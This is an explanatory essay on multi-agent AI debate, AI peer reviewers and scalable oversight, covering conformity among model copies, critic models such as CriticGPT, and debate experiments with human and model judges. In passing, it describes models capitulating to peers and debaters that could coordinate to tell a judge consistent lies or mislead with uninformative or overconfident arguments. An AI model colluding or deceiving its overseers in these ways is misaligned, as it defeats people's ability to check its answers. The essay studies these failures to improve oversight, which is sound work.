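Mixing weak models often fails to help. In six of eight comparisons by Bertalanič and Fortuna, teams that combined two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did worse than a team of copies of the better model. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed groups of similar size seldom beat the best group of copies. Mixing also doesn't necessarily preserve a range of ideas. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debate produced less varied creative work than voting did, even with five model families.

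Diversity among judges may still affect who persuades whom. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of three to seven AI judges discuss which side of a debate was right. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones corrected themselves, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, the reverse was true. But none of the ways of combining AI judges significantly improved the group's accuracy, and adding more judges didn't help.

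### Attempts to limit conformity

Making models less willing to follow a majority has the same trade-off as instructing them against sycophancy. Hao and colleagues restrained copies that seemed likely to adopt another copy's answer, without using information about which answer was right. This prevented good changes as well as bad ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Choi and colleagues locked in each copy's answer once it was right, which raised Qwen's average to between 82% and 84%. This shows how much a perfect version could achieve, but it requires already knowing the answers. Two practical versions, which used the majority's answer as a guide, scored above ordinary debate but below the plain vote.

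A more elaborate method has produced better results. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program called DEAR to decide which replies each model should read. After every round, DEAR measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are, chooses which replies to pass on and adjusts how much randomness each model uses. The debating models are not retrained. DEAR learned from practice questions with known answers, so it could learn which patterns of reading tended to lead to correct answers.

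With copies of Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3% on four sets of math problems, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a majority vote. On four other sets of questions, the averages were 73.7%, 65.5% and 68.2%. DEAR also beat ordinary debate with two stronger models, raising the math average from 49.3% to 62.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 51.1% to 58.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers don't report a majority vote for those two models, so the results don't show whether debating helped them more than voting would have.

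DEAR chooses which critiques to pass on, as a human go-between does. Removing this step hurt its results more than removing any other part. A person usually has to choose without hundreds of practice questions to learn from.

### What carries over to different assistants

Batra and colleagues don't claim that their figures apply to larger models, and someone moving between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shouldn't expect the same ones. Current assistants may change their answers less readily. Qian's groups, which included GPT-5.6 models, rarely switched options on opinion questions. In Jawaid and colleagues' picture test, real peers often did little to make frontier models give up right answers. Assistants that keep their answers can't converge as completely as the copies on MAD Bench did.

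Different assistants probably also start with more independent answers than three copies of one model, but their answers aren't fully independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth only about 2.2 independent votes before any of them had seen another's answer. Greater independence would give the assistants more differences to discuss, but also more independence to lose through the exchange.

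Whatever the size of the models, B's agreement is worth less once B has read A's answer than if B had reached the same answer alone. How much less depends on how readily B switches to A's answer. Suppose A and B disagree on a yes-or-no question, so that one of them must be right, and B then switches. The odds that A is right are multiplied by B's correction rate (how often it switches when A is right) divided by its capitulation rate (how often it switches when A is wrong). If the two rates are equal, B's agreement is no evidence that A is right.

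B's agreement would double the odds that A is right, at Claude Sonnet 5's rates of 97% and 48% with three invented peers in the picture test. If the relay had considered A and B equally likely to be right, A's chance would rise from 50% to about 67%. A third assistant that saw only the original question and sided with A would multiply the odds by four, raising A's chance from 50% to 80%, if it is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the others'.

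## Eight AI reviewers reading the same papers

Copies of one model often fail on the same questions, so the obvious remedy is to use assistants from different companies. Peer review offers a way to test whether this helps. Before a journal or conference decides whether to publish a research paper, several specialists normally criticize it separately, and some conferences publish their reviews.

### Eight models and 1,404 submissions

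On December 3, 2026, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues submitted a study of 1,404 papers sent to six machine-learning conferences. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), they tested eight models from different families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Even combined, the eight models' reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

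That second figure sounds worse than it is, because adding people to a panel also helps less and less. Suppose any two human reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.3. The average rating of *k* reviewers then correlates with another person's rating at

0.3√*k* / √(1 + 0.3(*k* − 1))

This is 0.41 for three reviewers and 0.48 for eight, so a panel of eight models that does as well as three people isn't far behind eight people. The figure also doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from shared errors and how much from each model being a worse judge than a person.

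When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Copies of one model also converge in debate, but these models came from eight families.

In a separate experiment, nine AI adjudicators read reviews of each paper and recommended accepting or rejecting it. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. All nine recommended accepting one rejected paper after reading its AI reviews, but a majority recommended rejecting it after reading the human reviews.

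If nine adjudicators each tossed a coin, they would all contradict the real decision on only 0.2% of submissions, so their disagreements with it were far from independent, even when they had human reviews. But the comparison between 11.2% and 5.8% favors the human reviews, because the conferences had those same reviews when they decided. A fairer test would give the adjudicators reviews by people the conference had not consulted.

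### How often reviewers make the same criticism

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared individual criticisms instead of ratings. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the pre-peer-review versions of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The models could open the supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web, but could make at most five criticisms per paper. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging 2,960 human and AI criticisms.

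The researchers paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another and used GPT-5.4 to find pairs that described the same problem with the same part of the paper. Between two AI reviewers, 20.9% of pairs matched, compared with 3.4% between two human reviewers.

Part of that sixfold gap comes from the length of the reviews. When two reviewers make the same four points, 4 of the 16 possible pairs of points match (25%), but when they make the same nine, only 9 of 81 match (11%). The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human ones 8.8, so length alone could produce roughly a twofold gap. The human reviewers might also have overlapped more if they had been limited to their five most important criticisms.

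The AI reviewers also overlapped in which human criticisms they found. One AI reviewer found 26.9% of the criticisms that a given person had made. Three working independently at that rate would together find 1 − 0.731³, or about 61%. Three actually found 46.3%, about as many as two independent reviewers would. Some criticisms are more obvious than others, so even reviewers with no shared habits would probably fall short of 61%.

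The models also made criticisms that no human reviewer had made. These were 26.0% of the models' criticisms, and the scientists judged 81.8% of them correct, so about a fifth of all the models' criticisms were both correct and new. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of a method the researchers had used. The scientist judging the review said they didn't regularly read the code because it took too long.

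Kim and colleagues also simulated different panels using the 53 papers that had three human and three AI reviews:

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Made by only one reviewer | Made by only one reviewer, and correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 people, 1 AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 person, 2 AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

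By this measure, replacing one person with a model didn't reduce the number of useful criticisms, while replacing all three cut it by more than half. The last column understates how useful the all-AI panel was, though, because a five-criticism limit kept the models' reviews short and a serious flaw doesn't count if two or three of them found it.

### What changing companies adds

Neither study shows how much greater the overlap would have been with several copies of one model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) made that comparison for lists of defects. Of the defects that at least one of two reviewers found, both found 52.2% when one model reviewed twice and 37% to 46% when two different models reviewed. Using a different model therefore reduced the overlap only modestly.

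Models can disagree much more about how serious the problems are. Among the six AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested, the correlation between any two reviewers' rankings of the same papers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave at least a "weak accept" to 96% and 99% of the papers, while the two Claude models gave one to only 7% to 17%. So if a go-between sees Gemini approve of an answer and Claude object to it, the difference may just reflect how strict each model usually is.

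Models also seem to share preferences about what to criticize. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models and human reviewers raised many of the same themes. But the models complained especially often about weak comparisons with existing methods, while people more often complained that a paper hadn't properly analyzed how much computing its method needed. A fourth model with the same preference would add little of the criticism that people raised more often.

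### Human reviews as an imperfect standard

An AI review that differs from a human one isn't necessarily worse, because human reviewers also disagree with each other. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested its consistency in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees separately review about a tenth of its submissions. Kim and colleagues recount that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Across all the papers they both reviewed, the committees disagreed on about 26% in 2014 and 23% in 2021.

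The 11.2% in Wei's study isn't an error rate for the AI adjudicators, because a second human committee would probably have reversed many of the decisions too. Nine good judges could all disagree with a decision because it was poor. The adjudicators disagreed with the decisions more often after reading AI reviews. Inconsistent decisions don't by themselves explain this, since the decisions were the same either way, but the advantage of using the conference's own reviews might.

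The weaknesses that AI reviewers miss should also be compared with what human reviewers miss. In Kim and colleagues' study, a second human reviewer made only 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, slightly fewer than an AI reviewer did. Some of the human criticisms weren't worth repeating. The three models together made 46.3% of all the human criticisms and 59.2% of those that the scientists judged correct, significant and well supported, so they still missed about four in ten of the good ones. Wei's omission figure also doesn't count valid problems that only the models noticed.

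King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, go further and argue that AI reviews are now better than those of well-paid experts. They compared 134 human reviews with reviews by Claude Opus. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated the AI review higher every time. Three former journal editors looked at ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Claude may have similar standards for reviews, so the editors' verdict is better evidence, though ten pairs is a small sample.

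But even an AI review that is better than any human review can add little to another AI review that makes the same points. King and Worthington themselves warn that AI reviews could push science toward more uniform arguments and conclusions.

Recent "human" reviews may also have involved AI. ICML, another machine-learning conference, banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models. In a survey described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026), 22.5% of the respondents under the ban said they had used one anyway.

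Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, looked for the effects of such use in the reviews themselves. For each pair of reviews of the same paper, Gusev calculated overlap by dividing the number of shared problems by the number in the shorter list. At the ICLR conference, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 review cycle to 21.3% in 2027. Over the same period, the number of new problems that a third review added to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

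An AI-text detector flagged some of these reviews. In the two most recent cycles, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording doesn't explain most of this gap, because overlap rose by at most 0.9 percentage points when a model reworded older human reviews without changing their content. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and the detector can't show that AI caused the increase. If AI use did contribute, studies that treat recent conference reviews as purely human will understate how much people and models differ.

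### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can test reviewers without relying on human reviews by putting known errors into a paper and seeing who finds them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors were as small as a typo or a changed sign in an equation. Others were blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100 or a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion.

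The researchers tested several prompts. The shortest asked only for a referee report. A 471-word version told the model to check citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency between sections, and gave brief examples. They also had the models review clean copies and measured what share of the reported problems were clearly false.

| Model and field | Errors found, short prompt | Errors found, 471-word prompt | False reports, short prompt | False reports, 471-word prompt |
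|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% | 68.9% | 8.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% | 76.1% | 9.2% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% | 52.5% | 1.0% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 43.9% | 65.9% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 11.9% | 20.9% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11.1% | 48.9% | 3.5% | 21.4% |

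With the short prompt, the best and worst models differed by about 50 percentage points. With the longer prompt, models found more errors in every case, but a larger share of their reports were false. A panel of three AI judges decided which errors each review had found. On one paper, a human annotator agreed with 127 of the panel's 132 decisions. The test used errors that someone can point to on the page, so the results don't show how well models judge whether a paper is original or important.

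The differences in detection rate matter when an assistant finds nothing wrong. Suppose a relay thinks there is a 50% chance that a document contains a particular error. If Gemini, which has an 11.9% detection rate in the table, doesn't mention the error, the chance falls only to 47%. If GPT-5.5, which has a 76.1% rate, doesn't mention it, the chance falls to 19%. Three assistants finding nothing may therefore be little more reassuring than the best one finding nothing.

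Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with programs that check calculations and a step that retrieves the cited papers. Skepthical found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors and 76.7% of the machine-learning errors, barely more than GPT-5.5 found alone with the 471-word prompt. Its advantage was a lower rate of false reports, which made up only 2.8% of the problems it raised in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning.

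Some systems found different errors. On the astrophysics papers, correlations between the errors detected by each pair of six systems or groups of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means the errors coincided no more often than chance. For Skepthical and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the correlation on citations and numbers was only about 0.04. Both used Claude Opus 4.7, so using different companies' models can't fully explain why systems found different errors.

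Skepthical had to open the cited papers, while Claude Code could have but never did. Skepthical found 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 26.7%. On the machine-learning papers, where the models seemed to know the literature better, opening the cited papers gave no clear advantage. The study can't show whether GPT, Claude and Gemini made different mistakes from one another, because it combined their results before calculating the correlations.

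Giving the second assistant a source that the first one didn't read may therefore help more than choosing another company's assistant. In the lease example, the person relaying answers would upload the lease itself and ask for the clause that supports each claim.

### Showing an AI assessment to only one reviewer

A journal with an AI assessment of a paper and two human reviewers can show the assessment to both, one or neither. Gans (2026) argues in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* that showing it to only one may be best. A human review is useful to the editor for what it adds to the assessment. If both reviewers read the same assessment, they may repeat its mistakes, look into the same issues and miss the same problems. If only one reads it, the journal gets one review that builds on the assessment and another that doesn't depend on it.

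For example, suppose a paper has ten flaws and the assessment identifies four. A reviewer who hasn't read the assessment finds each flaw 30% of the time. A reviewer who has read it reports all four of its flaws, but finds each of the other six only 20% of the time because their attention is drawn to those four. The two reviewers work separately.

| Who sees the assessment | Flaws found, on average | If it instead helps its reader find 40% of the other flaws |
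|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| One reviewer | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Both reviewers | 6.2 | 7.8 |

In the first case, showing the assessment to a second reviewer does more harm than good. In the second case, the assessment saves reviewers enough work that they search the rest of the paper more thoroughly, so the journal should show it to both reviewers. Gans doesn't claim that one policy is always best, because the choice depends on how the assessment changes what reviewers look for.

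If both reviewers already consult similar chatbots privately, hiding the journal's assessment won't make their reviews independent. *Fighting Fire with Fire* makes the same point about reviewers who rely on similar models without telling the editor. Gans suggests that sharing an official assessment could even help if it replaces some of this private use, although giving it to only one reviewer might still work better.

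A journal could test the policies without knowing how good each paper is. Gans proposes randomly varying who receives the assessment and comparing how much the reviewers disagree. If they disagree less after both see it, they may have lost independence, or the assessment may have corrected their mistakes, so the comparison has to include different levels of sharing.

### The same draft critique in every chat

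A go-between who pastes one assistant's critique into two other chats and asks whether it is right is doing what Gans warns against. Both assistants may accept the critique's objections and miss whatever it missed.

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) shows that a shared misleading message can badly distort a panel's judgments. Six open models judged whether items from safety datasets were harmful, first alone and then after reading a message from a supposed peer that gave the wrong label. In the control, the peer said nothing. On average, the models wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless items in the control and 87.5% after the misleading message. The panel's majority vote wrongly flagged 43.0% in the control and 100% after the message.

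The shared message had already misled most of the voters, so the vote couldn't correct the mistake. The test was harsher than an ordinary relay because the message was always wrong, whereas a draft critique usually contains some sound objections.

A go-between with two other assistants can copy Gans's arrangement by showing the draft critique to one and giving the other only the original question, the answer and any source documents. The first can develop the draft's objections or find mistakes in them, while the second looks for problems on its own.

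Waiting until both assistants have answered before sharing the draft also keeps it from influencing their first answers, but only if they don't know what it covers. Gans points out that if reviewers know in advance which issues an assessment will check, it can change what they investigate even when it arrives after their reviews. A go-between who writes "another AI is already checking the math" may get a critique that skips the math. None of these studies tested that sentence on an assistant, but the go-between loses nothing by leaving it out.

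## People who use one model's critique to check another

A critique can help the person who asked for it even if the assistant being critiqued never sees it. Suppose someone who can't program asks an assistant for code that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". The code checks whether a file's path begins with "/safedir". A second assistant objects that files in a folder called "/safedir-old" would also pass. The person couldn't have found the flaw, but they can compare the two names and see that the objection is right.

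*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to introduce a model that OpenAI trained to critique code. Such critics are one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't reliably check unaided.

### Why a flaw can be easier to judge than an answer

Irving and colleagues rank tasks by what a person can do. People can demonstrate some tasks. For others, such as a robot's backflip, they can only judge the result. With harder tasks, they can't tell whether an answer is right until someone points out what is wrong with it. That objection may also be mistaken, so someone may have to point out its flaw, and so on.

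"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI agents advise a person on a vacation. The first recommends Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person only has to settle this last point, which doesn't require knowing everything about both places.

The same method can reduce a huge calculation to one small check. Suppose an assistant states how many prime numbers there are below a million, with separate counts for the lower and upper halves, and the person confirms that these add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. A second assistant names that half, the first splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The person checks whether that number is prime.

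This works only if the critic picks a faulty half every time. If it ever picks a correct half, the search ends at a number the first assistant counted correctly, and the error remains.

### What the argument assumes

A critique exposes an error only if the critic finds the error and the person recognizes that the objection is sound. The person also has to reject mistaken objections. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic finds the error in 60 of the wrong answers but also raises a false objection to 270 of the 900 right ones.

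Someone who believes every critique will reject 60 wrong answers and 270 right ones. Someone who recognizes 90% of the real flaws and dismisses 80% of the invented ones will reject 54 wrong answers and 54 right ones. The second person keeps 216 more right answers and misses only six more errors, but half of the answers they reject are still right.

Irving and colleagues worry that people may not be good enough judges. People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, and a long debate may be impossible to follow even if each step is easy to check. One warning sign is that every new message reverses the judge's opinion, even late in the debate. A relay can look for this by writing down, after each message, how likely they think the answer is to be right.

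The two assistants should also be about equally capable, because a much stronger one may be able to defend a false claim that the weaker one can't refute. Someone who uses a free assistant to check a more capable paid one may have this problem. The critic also can't expose an error that both assistants make.

Finally, the argument depends on the two assistants not coordinating. Irving and colleagues make debate a contest with one winner because agents rewarded together could tell the human judge consistent lies. In a relay, ChatGPT gets no reward for defeating Claude. Even without deliberate coordination, the check could fail if the assistants are as agreeable as those in Coyne's and Sudmann's conversations.

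### Judges who hadn't read the story

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which digit an image showed. The programs debated without language, by revealing one pixel at a time to a third program. With six pixels, debate raised the third program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested debate with people. Nineteen participants, mostly from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge hadn't read the story but could see short passages the debaters quoted. Software marked genuine quotations so the judge could trust them.

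For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who had read the story. The researchers told this adviser to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning one adviser, even though the debates were about a third shorter.

With a single adviser, 52% of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the mistakes. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind. If an objection changes a go-between's mind, they can avoid stopping too early by letting the first assistant answer it.

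In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of stories but had language models debate. The table compares the judges' accuracy.

| Experiment | Debaters and advisers | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
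| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who had read the stories scored at least 89%, and the human judges in the second row did almost as well. But when Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, debate was no better than a single adviser. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been too weak a debater or that their prompts didn't bring out its ability. Khan and colleagues had each model write 16 versions of an argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive.

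Selecting for persuasiveness made model judges less accurate when they heard only one adviser, but more accurate when they heard two opposing debaters, because it helped the side with the right answer more. A go-between who finds an assistant's defense of its answer convincing should therefore still look for a reply to it.

### How much of the benefit came from the story

Judges who can't see the story learn facts from the debaters' quotations, so debate might help them just by supplying information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) separated this effect from help with reasoning. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with weaker language models in place of human judges.

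Debate beat a single adviser on all nine sets. When only the debaters could read a source article, judges who heard a debate did better than judges who answered without help, but no better than judges who were given the article. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate gave little or no advantage over an unaided answer. In the lease example, reading the relevant clause is probably better than hearing two assistants argue about it.

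The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it would in ordinary use, because assistants normally try to give the right answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the adviser chose which answer to defend. Judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so their approval was no evidence that the answer was right. Adding an opponent made judges slightly worse at accepting right answers and much better at rejecting wrong ones.

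Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the person does with a rejected answer. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a person judges its answers as accurately as Khan and colleagues' human judges did, rejecting 12% of the right answers and accepting 12% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the person accepts 792 right ones and 12 wrong ones, and rejects 108 right ones and 88 wrong ones. Their verdicts are correct 88% of the time, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

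But 98.5% of the answers they accept are right, so they can still use the debate to decide which answers need less further checking. A person who looks more closely at the 196 answers they reject gains a lot from the debate, while one who simply replaces them with the opposite answer ends up slightly worse off. In practice, a judge who knew that the assistant was usually right would also reject fewer answers.

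### A critic for code

ChatGPT's training relied on people who rated its answers, and those people were missing bugs in the code it wrote. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to quote faulty passages and explain what was wrong with them.

To get training examples with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. A separate model learned to predict their ratings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. Finally, they generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

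predicted rating + *b* × number of passages criticized

Raising the bonus *b* favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. A go-between who asks for "every possible problem" makes much the same choice. The researchers didn't know what balance would help raters most.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attribute most of the gap to three causes, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they didn't know some of the software libraries, and some of the bugs were very difficult. On bugs that ChatGPT made itself, raters preferred the model-written critique to the human one 63% of the time.

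The researchers also gave some contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft to edit. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. But they still contained more of both than unaided people's critiques, so some false objections got past the contractors. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* adds that another contractor preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted more than 60% of the time.

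So people mostly contributed by removing bad objections. The oversight argument requires this skill, and they had some of it. But they were experienced programmers who could run the code, so the result doesn't show how well someone who can't program would do.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave only 6% of the "flawless" answers similarly low ratings.

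The critic clearly helped people find errors that the first rater had missed, but the comparison exaggerates how much. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, unlike the 6%. A reviewer who has just read an objection may also be more willing to mark an answer down. The 24% also means that about three in four objections didn't lead the reviewer to lower the rating substantially.

### Debates that hide errors

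In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (October 2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues examined whether debate helps find errors in another model's work. Two models discussed whether an answer contained a mistake, and a model gave the verdict. The tasks included checking whether a math problem met a list of requirements and whether the evidence supported a claim.

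Models assigned opposite sides to defend misstated the requirements and made overconfident claims, such as calling a correct answer "fundamentally flawed". For four of the six model pairs, these debates scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that penalizes missed errors more than false alarms. Models asked to reach agreement repeated each other, and a stronger model sometimes gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker one.

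Only a third version did better on average than the stronger model alone. In it, each debater was asked to supply evidence the other had missed, concede correct points and look for weaknesses in its own claims. A program also checked the debaters' quotations against the original text.

Chen and colleagues argue that pairs of models have great potential because they rarely make the same mistakes. A perfect judge who always sided with the model that was right would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model of each pair. This is less impressive than it sounds because the questions have only two possible verdicts. Even a partner that tossed a coin would be right on half of the better model's mistakes, so a perfect judge could cut the errors by 50%.

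Chen and colleagues also prove that competitive debate doesn't guarantee any improvement, because debaters who care only about winning may send messages that give the judge no information. But they analyze the worst outcome of competitive debate and the best outcomes of the other two kinds, so the proof doesn't show that competitive debate usually fails. They accept that it worked in the experiments with stories.

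Another difference is that in some of these debates the judge was the same model as one of the debaters, whereas Khan and colleagues' human judges had no side and did much better than the model judges in the same study. A person may be harder than a model to mislead with an overconfident claim. A go-between can still borrow from the third version by asking the critic to say which parts of the answer are right and to quote the passage it objects to, so that the go-between can check the quotation.

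### Wrong code that passes its tests

OpenAI's contractors made up the subtle bugs they inserted. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead used real mistakes by AI agents. In November 2026, they had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches, or proposed code changes, to Django, a program for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but the researchers counted 55 as wrong after applying stricter tests and rechecking every label.

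The reviewers could read the code, run programs and write their own tests. The researchers also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, although the difference for Sonnet wasn't statistically clear. But even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Opus at medium effort accepted only about two percentage points more of them than at high effort and cost 20% less.

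Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected 205 of 495 wrong patches (41%) and 27 of 315 correct ones (9%). By the researchers' count, about one in six AI-written Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail stricter ones. At these rates, a reviewer's approval lowers the chance that such a patch is wrong only from 17% to 11%, while a rejection raises it to 49%. The go-between therefore learns much more from an objection than from approval, but still has to find out whether the objection is right.

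Most rejections of wrong patches named the defect that made the stricter test fail, so a programmer reading them would have known where to look. Most false alarms criticized behavior that the official solution shared. Someone with the official solution could have dismissed those quickly, but a go-between normally has no such solution to compare against.

The stricter tests may also have been too strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked. A reviewer that accepted those patches may have read the bug report differently. Without those 32 patches, the evidence that high effort beats low effort is no longer convincing for any model.

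The study had no human judge and used only one program. Shen and colleagues also chose patches that had already passed one set of tests, which removed the easier mistakes. Someone who asks a model to critique another model's unchecked first draft can expect it to catch a larger share of the errors.

### Choosing between research proposals

A person can sometimes confirm a bug by running the code, but no short test can settle a critic's claim that a research plan isn't worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and recruited experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5.

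Four researchers first scored each group of proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterward for preferences held with strong confidence. Some disagreements had arisen only because one researcher had misread a proposal.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were confident. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing.

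With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's advantage over guessing is doubtful. The 77% is also an estimate, and agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

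Fable 5 did better (69%) on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how closely each one addressed it. A model might do better with more time, or if asked to give specific objections instead of choosing a proposal, but this test didn't measure either.

The result matters for oversight because the researchers' preferences were the only standard available. If a model rates one proposal higher, a non-expert can't check that verdict the way they could check the folder names. They can still use any factual objection in its critique, such as that a proposed experiment has no control group.

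### People with several answers in front of them

The human judges in the story experiments read arguments for sides that the researchers had assigned, not answers that several assistants had given on their own. The experiments therefore don't show whether agreement between assistants makes people trust an answer too much, whether disagreement makes them check, or whether people choose better than a majority vote would.

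Research on people using one chatbot gives some reason to worry about the first two. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that some participants accepted a chatbot's answers without checking them, even though they had fact-checking tools. Others asked the same chatbot to confirm its answers. Participants also agreed more often with a warm-toned chatbot, specifically when its information was wrong. If people accept a chatbot's confirmation of its own claim, they will probably find a second company's assistant at least as reassuring.

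A written explanation can also make a false claim more believable. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites an experiment in which people accepted more false claims when a language model had supplied evidence for them. A relay who reads three assistants' answers gets three explanations, and if all three contain the same mistake, each may make it seem more plausible.

But *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that some chatbot users may check answers out of routine rather than distrust, since they can quickly compare an answer with an outside source or ask for a new one. If so, someone who always checks answers against the lease will do so whether or not the assistants agree.

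Such a routine would be valuable, because a vote's mistakes aren't confined to the questions on which assistants disagree. Suppose three assistants perform like the earlier voters who were each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. For 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| Assistants' answers | Questions | Majority is wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against one | 240 | 48 | 20.0% |
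| All the same | 760 | 104 | 13.7% |

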